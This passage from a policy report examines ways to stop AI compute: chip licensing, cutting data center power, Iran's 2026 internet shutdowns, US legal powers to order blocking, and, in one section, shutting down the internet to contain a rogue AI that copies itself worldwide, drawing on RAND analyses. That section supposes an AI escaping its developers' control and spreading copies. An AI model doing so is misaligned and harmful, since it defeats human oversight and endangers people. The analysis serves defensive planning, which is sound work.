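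By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had made only minimal changes to this and two related bills, but both chambers still had to pass the package. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against Chinese companies remotely using chips in foreign data centers.

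### Cutting off the electricity

A government with authority over the data center can stop its chips without this technology by having the power company disconnect the site from the grid. This shuts down everything that depends on the grid, including the cooling and network equipment. A training job loses the work it has done since it last saved its progress, but the customer can resume it when the power returns.

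Like disconnection, a power cut can affect a site's lawful customers. An operator can often switch off a single room or row of servers, but the power company may control only the supply to the whole site, so officials would need the operator's help to avoid cutting off those customers.

An order to cut the power would normally have to come from the host country's government, a regulator or a court. Norway could have the power cut at Glomfjord, but the United States could only ask Norway to do it. A chip licence is different because someone in another country who holds the signing key can refuse to renew it, even if the host government objects.

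On-site generation limits what a power cut can do. Data centers usually have batteries to cover the first minutes and diesel generators for longer outages. Spring's 288 servers would need roughly 5 megawatts including cooling. At about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, that is

5,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.25 litres ≈ 30,000 litres a day

or about one large road tanker. Officials could wait for the tanks to run dry and stop new deliveries. A one-gigawatt site would need 200 such tankers a day, so it couldn't run on delivered diesel for long.

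However, some large AI sites generate their own electricity from piped gas. If a site could run entirely on gas, cutting its grid connection would have little effect, and officials would also have to get the gas company to shut off the supply. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might keep some of its chips running indefinitely. In both cases, inspectors could switch off the generators or servers if the authorities let them into the building.

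### The dispute over remote disabling

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed any mechanism for disabling its chips remotely, stating in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It lists machines that use Nvidia chips and could be dangerous if they stopped suddenly, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia particularly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent.

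Part of this objection doesn't apply to licences that are publicly documented and limited to data center chips. A regulator also can't use a licence to stop a chip on command; it can only decline to renew the licence. To stop chips by taking down the regulator's computers, an attacker would have to keep them down until the licences expired. With 30-day licences, the regulator would have time to repair the damage, but with one-hour licences, an attack could stop chips around the world the same day. Spare licences would help chips keep running through an attack, but they would also help an operator that the regulator wanted to stop.

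Nvidia was also responding to accusations from China. After the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain possible backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. *Nvidia warns of disaster* reports that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this. American proposals for such features give foreign buyers a reason to worry about future chips, even if the accusation about existing ones is false.

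A buyer that fears a remote shutdown may choose Chinese chips, which an American licence wouldn't cover. But Petrie expects licensing to increase some sales, because a government might allow exports of licensed chips to customers that otherwise couldn't have them. A company that can't get advanced chips any other way might accept the condition, while one that can already buy them freely would take on a new risk for little benefit.

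Operators in friendly countries would also depend on the regulator. A Norwegian data center with only lawful customers would need new licences every month, and a political dispute with Washington could interrupt them. Sharing signing power between countries would reduce that risk. If each licence needed signatures from two of three countries, such as the United States, Norway and Japan, Washington couldn't stop the Norwegian site on its own. However, it would also need Norway or Japan to agree before it could stop Spring, because those two countries could still sign licences for the chips that Spring rents.

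## Shutting down a country's internet, or the whole internet

A government that couldn't isolate a data center or stop its chips could still shut down the internet nationwide. Governments have often done this during protests, elections and wars. *Internet Shutdowns*, a tracker run by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, counted 96 shutdowns in 14 countries between January 2025 and early 2026. The records show how quickly a shutdown takes hold, who stays online and what it costs, although these governments weren't trying to limit AI. Researchers have also considered shutting down the entire internet to contain an AI system that had escaped human control.

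### How governments close their networks

A government usually starts by giving orders to the companies that run the country's international gateways, where its networks meet foreign ones. A gateway operator can withdraw its BGP announcements, which leaves foreign networks without a route into the country, or it can keep announcing the routes and discard the packets that arrive. If the government mainly wants to stop crowds from organising, it may order mobile operators to switch off data service and leave fixed lines alone. It can also close the gateway to everyone except approved users.

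Iran has used all of these methods. During protests in 2019, its networks withdrew many routes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that the share of Iran's address ranges visible from abroad fell from 85% to as low as 55%. In 2022, the authorities switched off mobile networks at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in all. They kept fixed lines running to limit the economic and political damage, according to Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. In the two shutdowns of 2026, the gateway discarded packets while 80–88% of the address ranges stayed visible. This method makes exceptions easy because the routes still exist, so the gateway only has to let chosen traffic through.

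How fast a government can shut down its country's internet depends largely on how many companies it has to order to act. Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). The only other main gateway belongs to a research institute and mostly serves universities. On 8 January 2026, traffic from Iran fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and was effectively zero less than two hours later, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026). Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka counted the Iranian machines that answered scans from abroad before and after that date, and found that the number fell by 99% at the state telephone company, 96% at commercial ISPs and 94% on mobile networks. Such similar falls at separately run companies suggest that one operator upstream of all of them cut the traffic.

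Egypt's government cut off the internet for about five days in early 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. To do this, it had to get each of the country's several large ISPs to withdraw its routes. In a country like the United States, where many networks have their own links abroad, the same order would have to reach far more companies. As with a data center's suppliers, the more operators have to comply, the more likely it is that at least one link stays up.

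### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

Iran's January shutdown followed protests over the economy that had grown into demands for a change of leadership. The authorities began easing it after about ten days, but service remained limited and unstable. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the government cut the connection again, this time for 88 days. (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86, because their scans show the full collapse only on 1 March.)

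| | January | 28 February to 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total cutoff | About 10 days | 88 days |
| Machines visible from abroad at the lowest point | About 19,000, or 2% of normal | About 10,000, or 1% of normal |
| Domestic network | Cut at first | Kept running |
| Access for approved users | Very little | Substantial and growing |

When Iran's spring shutdown entered its 37th day, the outage monitor NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide shutdown on record (CP24, *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). But Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted nearly six months, according to *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring company Kentik. Madory adds that Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

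The domestic network in the table is the National Information Network, a state-run system that lets Iranians use local banks, apps and websites without a connection to the rest of the world. Filterwatch (2026), which monitors internet controls in Iran, notes that the network had usually kept working in earlier shutdowns. In January the state cut it too, along with landlines and the special SIM cards that gave favoured people unfiltered access. In the spring, Factnameh's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) reported that domestic services remained available.

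By then the government had also created exceptions to the shutdown. State-backed mobile operators sold a service called Internet Pro to selected customers, and officials and friendly media figures had special SIM cards. In April, Iran's Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register for Internet Pro, according to Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). Madory found that the approved traffic was orders of magnitude larger in the spring than in January, but still a fraction of its normal level.

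When the government began restoring access on 26 May, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at about 40%, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Connectivity measures whether devices can connect, while traffic measures how much data they exchange. Two days later traffic had reached about 60%, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), which attributes the shortfall to deliberate throttling. TIC's chief executive said that service needed several days to recover after such a long interruption. Both explanations may be partly right, since a government spokesperson later confirmed that some agencies slow the internet on purpose, as VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026) reports.

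Scans from abroad were even more misleading. After each restoration, the number of Iranian machines that seemed to answer rose to about 3.6 times its normal level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent test messages to whole blocks of addresses and got replies even from addresses that can't belong to a machine. They concluded that equipment at the gateway was producing most of the answers. Some machines seemed to have survived the shutdown only because their traffic ran through foreign networks and never passed the Iranian gateway. If countries agreed to close their networks in an emergency, inspectors would need several kinds of measurement to tell whether a country had done so.

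### Satellite connections

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, doesn't pass through Iran's gateways, so some Iranians used it during the shutdowns even though Iran bans it. UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026), citing Al Jazeera, reports prison terms of six months to two years for using or possessing terminals, and up to five years for importing or distributing them. A user also accused of spying could face the death penalty.

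Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the Iranian state body overseeing the internet, said that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals for the first time in January. The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* notes that he didn't specify how, though outside experts had also reported jamming. Neither account gives the number of terminals that stopped working or the amount of data the others carried.

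A few surviving terminals would connect only a small share of a country of 90 million people, but they could be enough for an AI developer, whose engineers need very little bandwidth to supervise a training run. However, an illegal dish would be hard to hide at a data center, because officials know where the building is and can inspect it.

### What a shutdown costs, and how anyone knows

Most estimates for Iran multiply the size of the digital economy by the length of the shutdown. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking site, starts from a yearly output of $371.2 billion, or about $1,016 million a day, and an official figure of 4% for the digital economy's share:

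0.04 × $1,016 million ≈ $40.6 million a day

Over 88 days that comes to about $3.6 billion, or 1% of a year's output. Other estimates are similar. A member of the Chamber of Commerce put the direct loss at $30–40 million a day, or $70–80 million including indirect losses. Fox News (2026) reported an estimate from a NetBlocks tool, which calculates what a country loses when its digital economy goes offline, of $1.56 million an hour for the January shutdown, or about $37 million a day.

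The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates that share an assumption tend to agree. Multiplying by the digital economy's share assumes that every digital business closed completely, although many kept serving customers over the domestic network. It also leaves out losses at other businesses, such as a factory that can't email its foreign suppliers. The share is uncertain too: Iran International puts it at 5–6%, which would raise the daily loss to $51–61 million. A deputy communications minister put direct losses at only $14.1 million a day, according to Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*.

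A fixed daily figure also doesn't reflect how losses build up. A shop with some savings may survive the first week offline but go bankrupt in the fourth. The Iranian government has acknowledged that many online businesses couldn't last more than three weeks, according to VOA.

The Internet Society tries to measure the damage statistically. Its method, explained in a document from the Internet Society (2025), deals with the problem that governments shut down the internet when a country is already in trouble, so a fall in output may come from the trouble itself. It first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. It then tests how output, unemployment and foreign investment vary with the predicted shutdowns. The loss is

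loss = effect per day × 100 × daily output × days × share of shutdowns of that type

For a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021, the document's example gives

0.0000085 × 100 × ($10.19 trillion ÷ 365) × 10 × 0.35 ≈ $83 million

This is about 0.03% of what India produces in ten days. If India's digital economy had the same share of output, Factnameh's method would put the loss at 4%, more than 130 times as much.

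The statistical result looks too low for a total shutdown, partly because of the formula's last term, 0.35. This is the share of India's shutdowns that year that were national or regional rather than blocks on particular services. Multiplying by it lowers the estimated cost of a total shutdown in a year when the government also blocked many apps, though the people who are offline lose just as much. The method also assumes that elections affect the economy only through shutdowns, which is doubtful because investors often wait for the result. The Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator*, which applies the formula, carries a warning that it doesn't distinguish national from regional shutdowns.

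Estimates of the worldwide total differ just as much. The Internet Society estimated the loss from all shutdowns over 12 months at about $83 million. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by the VPN review website Top10VPN, puts it at $19.7 billion, nearly 240 times as much. Top10VPN also counts social media blocks and slowed connections, but these can't explain a gap this large.

Internet restrictions also disrupt education and personal contact. In a nationwide survey published by the Iranian president's office, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to a business or lost income, 36.1% reported disrupted education, and 30.7% had trouble keeping in touch with family and friends. Only about 16% said the restrictions hadn't noticeably affected them.

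### What would have happened to AI chips

If Iran had had a cluster the size of the one at Glomfjord, the chips could have kept running during both shutdowns on any job whose data were already on site. In January, customers elsewhere in Iran would have lost access to the cluster because the domestic network was also down. In the spring, those customers could have used it almost as usual, while foreign customers would have lost access. If the government had wanted its AI project to continue, it could also have put the project's engineers on the list of approved users.

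Iranian companies renting chips abroad would have lost more. Jobs already running in another country would have continued, but their engineers couldn't have submitted new jobs or fetched results over an ordinary connection. A company with Internet Pro could probably have kept working. Established businesses with something to offer the government were the most likely to qualify, and they are also the most likely to rent large numbers of chips.

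Russia's recent shutdowns would have mattered even less to a cluster. Context (2026) cites a Top10VPN estimate that blackouts in Russia lasted a total of 37,166 hours in 2025 and affected 146 million people. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the total must include simultaneous outages in different places. The 146 million people are roughly Russia's whole population, but they were not necessarily all offline at once. Many of the cuts affected only mobile internet in particular regions, where the authorities said they were protecting against Ukrainian drones, so a data center on a fixed line would have stayed connected.

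A national shutdown would be a very expensive way to stop one company from using rented chips. Disconnecting Glomfjord alone would have the same effect on Spring as closing Norway's whole internet. Norway's economy produces about $500 billion a year. If a shutdown cost 4% of daily output, as Factnameh assumes for Iran, Norway would lose about $55 million a day, more than twice what Spring paid Nscale in the whole of 2025.

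### When outsiders cut off a country

In all of these cases, a government closed its own network. Outsiders can't give orders to a country's gateway operators, so to cut the country off they would need every foreign network that connects to it to drop the connection. On the evening of 8 January, Iran's TIC dropped its links to several foreign suppliers, including Gulf Bridge International and Russia's state-owned Rostelecom, and to all the networks with which it exchanged traffic for free. Iran could do this by itself within hours, but the United States would have needed Rostelecom's cooperation to do the same.

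Even a complete cutoff from outside would leave the country's internal network running, so local engineers could still use a domestic AI cluster, much as they could have in Iran in the spring of 2026. Residents would lose access to chips abroad, but foreign cloud providers could refuse service to restricted users without cutting off anyone else. Outsiders also couldn't easily exempt a particular hospital or newspaper, because they don't know the country's networks as well as its own government does.

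Damaging shared cables would also harm other countries, including those with no part in the dispute. A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz wouldn't be safe if Iran's infrastructure were attacked, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026). The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, replied that cables through the strait carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth and that damage would mainly disrupt communications in the region.

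### Shutting down the global internet

Shutting down the whole internet is a proposed response to an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, copies itself onto computers around the world and coordinates the copies over the internet. A shutdown would aim to stop the system from spreading further and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether this could contain the system. He assumes that the system threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government, and that the danger is likely and imminent. He considers only what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

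Vermeer discusses three targets: the routing system, the naming system and the physical links. To stop routing, the United States would need to control nearly all the largest backbone operators at once, and many are based in other countries. Network operators also have their own policies and monitoring systems, which would tend to reverse a sudden worldwide change. Even if the attempt succeeded, a capable AI system might set up its own routes through smaller networks or machines it controlled.

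Vermeer thinks the internet's naming system, DNS, looks easier to shut down. It depends on root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the records, so he expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. The AI system could meanwhile store the numeric addresses it needed. "DNS is a solution to a human problem", Vermeer writes, and losing it might not hinder such a system much. It would probably hinder the people trying to stop the system more.

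He considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. By one count the world has more than 1,500 internet exchanges, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables, plus private links and satellites. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to act together. Cutting some of the links would slow traffic and might isolate whole regions, but routers would send packets along other paths.

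A complete shutdown would leave every existing copy of the system running on its own machine. In Vermeer's terms, it would contain the system without eradicating it. People would then have to find and remove the copies by other means, and organise that work without the internet. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He also concludes that such poor remedies make it more important to prevent one.

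The analysis is preliminary and contains no tests, but Iran's experience supports its doubts about speed and reach. Iran took more than two hours to bring traffic near zero, even though it has one dominant gateway, state influence over its operators and years of practice. Thousands of machines remained visible from abroad afterwards. The Iranian authorities presumably wanted to keep some of those connections, which an emergency shutdown would try to close. Still, if even 1% of the world's connections survived, copies that exchanged only short messages could keep cooperating.

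Vermeer's pessimism comes partly from his assumptions. If other governments took part, controlling foreign operators would be less of an obstacle. If the AI system were less resourceful, it might depend on DNS as ordinary software does, and a shutdown would work better. But such a system is also less likely to be dangerous enough to justify turning off the internet.

### Deciding in time

If DNS lookups took a day to fail, much of the copying that a shutdown was meant to prevent could already have happened. A 1 TB model takes about 2.2 hours to send over a 1 Gbit/s connection. If every copy kept sending itself to one new machine at a time, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours, and one copy would become about a thousand within a day. This is an illustrative worst case. Each copy would need a server with enough suitable chips, which would probably slow the spread well before then.

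Acting quickly is difficult when nobody knows what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise, which RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI system or somebody else. Many said that existing capabilities weren't enough, and that if a rogue AI system was responsible, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

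The last judgement partly reflects the scenario, which began after the spread. Four runs of one exercise also can't show how a real government would decide. The disagreement over who was responsible is more informative, because a shutdown would make that harder to determine. Investigators trace cyberattacks by collecting records from many companies and countries, mostly over the internet. If officials shut down the internet before they knew who was attacking, they could lose the ability to find out. If China later turned out to be responsible, they would have crippled their own communications during a confrontation with a nuclear power.

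The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let q be the probability that the threat is real, r the amount by which a shutdown would reduce the probability of catastrophe if it is, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile if

q × r × H > C

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If a global shutdown cost 4% of daily output, as in Iran, the loss would be about $13 billion a day, or $395 billion over 30 days. This estimate is almost certainly far too low, because Iran kept its domestic network for most of its shutdown and richer countries depend more on the internet. If q is 10% and r is 20%, the harm averted would have to exceed about $20 trillion. If r is only 1%, it would have to exceed about $395 trillion, more than three years of world output.

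Supporters of keeping the option open can reply that human extinction would be worse than either figure, so even a small r might be enough. But r could be negative. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations among the functions that depend on the internet. Some people would die if hospitals couldn't get supplies or emergency services couldn't coordinate. The survivors would be trying to remove a hostile AI system with their own communications down. If the shutdown hindered them more than the system, no size of H would justify it. The case therefore depends on r, which nobody has measured.

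### Isolating parts of the network

Vermeer does not analyze more local measures, such as dividing networks into separate parts or cutting power to data centers, but he expects them to be critical to any overall strategy. A cloud provider could suspend the affected accounts, or an operator could disconnect one site while the rest of the internet stayed up for the people dealing with the crisis. If officials picked the wrong site, they would cause much less disruption than a wider internet shutdown would, and they could reverse it.

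Local isolation works only if someone knows where the copies are. The most capable models are easier to find because of their size. A 1 TB model needs about six B200s just to hold it in memory, so investigators could start with data centers that have servers with that much memory and leave phones and home computers until later. Smaller models would be much harder to find, and a system could spread one model over several machines. Chips that needed regular licences would make the search less urgent, but they are still only a proposal.

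The participants in RAND's exercise wanted three things in place before a crisis: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. A useful plan would name the officials who can order a disconnection and the engineers who would carry it out at each large data center. It would also give them a way to talk without the public internet, such as radio or leased lines, which they would have to practise using. If the plan included foreign operators, governments could close particular sites in several countries within hours, which the United States couldn't do alone.

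Planners would also have to decide who stays online. Iran had hardly any system for exceptions in January 2026 and a large one by April, so a government can build one fairly quickly. But each additional exemption weakens containment. If a machine at an exempt hospital is infected, for example, the AI system could use the hospital's connection.

Iran's exceptions also show how a government can abuse such a system. According to Madory, a spokesperson said in March that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". Of those surveyed, 78% called access to the internet unfair. A government that prepared to isolate networks in an AI emergency would have the same tools during the next protest. A plan limited to named data centers would be harder to misuse than one that covered the national gateways.

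Restoring the connection is also dangerous, because any copy left running could start spreading again, just as the spam resumed when McColo came back online. If officials had isolated individual data centers, they could inspect each one before reconnecting it, but after a global shutdown they would face enormous pressure to reconnect everything at once.

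## Legal power to order blocking and disconnection

A government needs legal authority to order a network operator to drop traffic, and the operator needs the order to be lawful because complying may break a contract with a customer. The United States has several powers that might apply, but Congress wrote them for wartime cables, foreign assets and telephone companies, and each fits an AI data center poorly in some way. The EU has gone further and required ISPs to block named news outlets, and India has rules for shutting off internet access across whole regions.

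### The wartime power over cables

Section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code lets the President close any facility for wire communication and remove its equipment, or put a government department in control of the facility. The President must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The power expires six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner by a resolution of both houses. Such a resolution may have no legal force, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't change people's legal rights by a resolution that never goes to the President.

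Congress added this part of the section in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. A congressional committee said the armed forces might have to close lines "without any delay whatsoever" and without time to negotiate contracts. The committee counted cables as wire, which supports applying the section to the fibre that carries internet traffic today. Some people see the section as a "kill switch" for the internet, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*, and Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a bill to amend it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticises the section because the President can act without asking Congress.

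Even so, the section would be poorly suited to cutting off one data center. Closing a cable station cuts off everyone who uses the cable. To block only one site's addresses, the President would probably have to put a department in control of the operators' equipment, so that its engineers could set the routers to discard traffic to and from those addresses. The government would have to compensate the owners for taking control. An owner who thought the offer too low would receive 75% of it and could sue for more. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of at most $5,000, but individuals could go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

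The President needs less justification to close radio stations than to close cables. A proclaimed disaster or "other national emergency" is enough, and the wording seems to cover mobile masts and satellite ground stations. In an emergency short of war, a President could therefore close wireless links but not the cables that data centers mainly depend on.

President Roosevelt used the section on 10 December 1941 to issue an order on radio stations and priority messages, and President Truman revoked the order in 1947. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the section "little used and largely forgotten", and no President is known to have used it to close part of the internet. Companies could challenge such an order in court, but judges would probably be reluctant to second-guess the President about a threat of war.

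### Sanctions and the exemptions for communication

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also applies in peacetime. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then freeze foreigners' property and prohibit transactions with them, usually through the Treasury or the Commerce Department. The Treasury could use this power to forbid American backbone operators to sell transit to a foreign data center. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

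Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody is liable in court for what they do in good faith to comply with the Act. A backbone operator that cut off a sanctioned customer would therefore have a defence if the customer sued for breach of contract. Section 606 expressly gives carriers similar protection only when they follow an order to give some messages priority.

The Act also doesn't let the President regulate personal communication, "directly or indirectly", if it transfers nothing of value. A second exemption, added in 1988, covers publications, films, news feeds and other informational materials in any medium. An appeals court explains the origin of this exemption in *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc*, available on OpenJurist. The Treasury repeats both exemptions in its regulations, such as one on FindLaw.

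Renting chips isn't free personal communication, since the customer pays for a valuable service. A finished model is harder to classify because people can publish and download it like a book, but its parameters are also working parts of a machine. The second exemption doesn't protect exports that the government already controls for certain national security and nonproliferation reasons, so a model's protection could depend on whether export rules cover it.

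Two federal courts considered the exemptions in 2020, in cases about ByteDance's TikTok. The Commerce Department had used the Act to prohibit American companies from providing the app with services including hosting and specially arranged transit and peering. Judges in Pennsylvania (*Marland v. Trump*) and Washington, D.C. (*TikTok v. Trump*) suspended the prohibitions. Both thought the department had probably violated the exemption for informational materials, because people use TikTok to share videos, and the Washington judge thought it had probably violated the exemption for personal communication too. President Biden withdrew the underlying order in 2021, before any appeals court had decided the question.

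A cluster that only trains models has little in common with TikTok, because its traffic consists of a company's commands and data. A site that runs a public chatbot is more like TikTok, since millions of people may use it to get and exchange information. The sanctions power is therefore legally weakest against running public chatbots, which is the use that blocking and disconnection would disrupt most.

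### Court orders against network operators

American courts can bind companies that aren't parties to a case. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction covers anyone who knows of it and acts "in active concert or participation" with the defendant. The Pricewert order applied to network suppliers on this basis. A supplier that deliberately keeps a defendant online fits the description fairly well, and better than a distant backbone operator that carries the defendant's packets along with everyone else's.

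The All Writs Act gives judges another way to order third parties to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court approved an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The company's facilities were closely involved in the suspected crime, and helping placed little burden on it. A backbone operator's routers are involved in a similar way, and adding an address range to a list takes almost no effort. But a filter could cut off innocent customers, whereas the telephone company was helping investigators carry out an ordinary surveillance order against one suspect.

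In either case, someone must first bring a claim that entitles them to the order. The government would have to show that the data center is breaking a law that courts can enforce by injunction, and the court must have power over the defendant. Pricewert's servers were in the United States, but a foreign data center with no American property or customers could argue that the court has no authority over it. The advantage of this procedure is that a judge examines the evidence and the parties can appeal.

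### The FCC and Chinese carriers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, can revoke a carrier's permission to operate. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires common carriers, which offer their services to the public, to have the FCC's authorization. The FCC can consider national security when deciding whether a service is in the public interest.

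In 2021 and 2022 the FCC revoked the authority of the American subsidiaries of China Telecom and China Unicom and of two smaller companies, Pacific Networks and ComNet. It found that the Chinese government could exploit, influence and control them, and that special conditions wouldn't remove the risk. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) notes that appeals courts upheld all these decisions.

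The revocations left other companies in the same groups with automatic permission to carry traffic within the United States. In April 2026, the FCC proposed excluding everyone on its Covered List from that permission. The list names communications equipment and services that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Excluded companies could still apply individually for permission. In a statement, FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the exclusion as the least controversial part of the plan.

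More controversially, the FCC asked whether it should forbid American carriers to connect to the excluded companies, or to any data center that a company on the list owns or operates. A ban on connecting to those data centers would come close to a standing order to disconnect them. The FCC compared the plan with its robocall rules. When it removes a phone company from its database of companies that are supposed to fight robocalls, other carriers must stop accepting that company's calls.

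On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). By late November it had not banned them from connecting to American networks. *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (The Straits Times) had reported in October that the FCC was still considering such a ban, along with one on running data centers in the United States. After the vote, *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ* (Tiền Phong) also described both bans as under consideration. China's commerce ministry accused the FCC of abusing its authority and demanded that it withdraw the decision on phone numbers.

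China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries, and that a ban would harm American companies with business in China. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that a large American telecom trade group also objected. China Unicom has an interest in staying connected, but the trade group's objection suggests that American companies also expect some harm from a ban.

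The FCC's legal argument for the ban is less secure than its record on revocations. Section 201(b) of the Communications Act outlaws unreasonable practices by carriers, and the FCC would treat connecting to an excluded company as one. But section 251(a) requires carriers to connect with one another. The FCC would read that duty as excluding companies that have lost their authority on security grounds. Judges would decide for themselves whether this is the best reading, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

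The FCC also accepts that section 214, as currently interpreted, doesn't generally cover services based on the Internet Protocol, which people use to reach rented chips. The proposed ban depends on who owns or operates a data center, so a British company's site would fall outside it even if a Chinese customer rented every chip.

### What ISPs may refuse to carry

In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals set aside the FCC's net neutrality rules, which had forbidden ISPs to block or slow lawful services. The decision, *In re MCP No. 185*, left ISPs freer to block traffic and reduced the FCC's power to order them to do so. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate "telecommunications services", which send the user's information without changing it, as common carriers. It does not let the FCC regulate "information services" that way, and the court decided that broadband is an information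 service because it gives the user the means to obtain, store or process information.

Without the federal net neutrality rules, an ISP can choose to stop carrying traffic to an AI data center if its contracts and state law allow it. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws remain in effect. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, so the FCC would struggle to order access providers to block a site. The Sixth Circuit case concerned broadband sold to the general public, so it doesn't directly settle how the law classifies the transit that backbone operators sell to other networks.

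ISPs also have less reason to block voluntarily since the Supreme Court narrowed their potential liability for customers' copyright infringement in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, a large American ISP, for continuing to serve customers it knew were downloading songs illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement.

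All nine justices voted to reverse the judgment against Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The majority held that an ISP is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, which is shown by encouraging it or providing a service designed for it. Knowing about the infringement isn't enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the new test too narrow. She warned that ISPs now face no "realistic possibility" of this kind of liability, whatever they know about their customers.

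*Cox* is a copyright case, and it wouldn't protect an ISP that broke sanctions. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that an ISP becomes responsible for a customer's conduct just by carrying the customer's traffic after a warning. A government that wanted ISPs to stop serving restricted users of AI chips would need a law that forbids the service, because a letter telling an ISP what its customer is doing would probably put little legal pressure on it.

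### Free speech and fair procedure

Opponents of a blocking order would invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company like Spring couldn't rely on it when operating in Singapore. But American customers could, citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court recognised a right to receive publications from abroad.

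ByteDance's second major case favours the government. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required the company to sell TikTok's American business or lose the services of American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a fairly lenient test, under which a law must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court chose this test because Congress was mainly worried about China collecting Americans' data, regardless of what they said on the app. An order based on how many chips a company rents would probably face the same test, since it wouldn't depend on what anyone says either.

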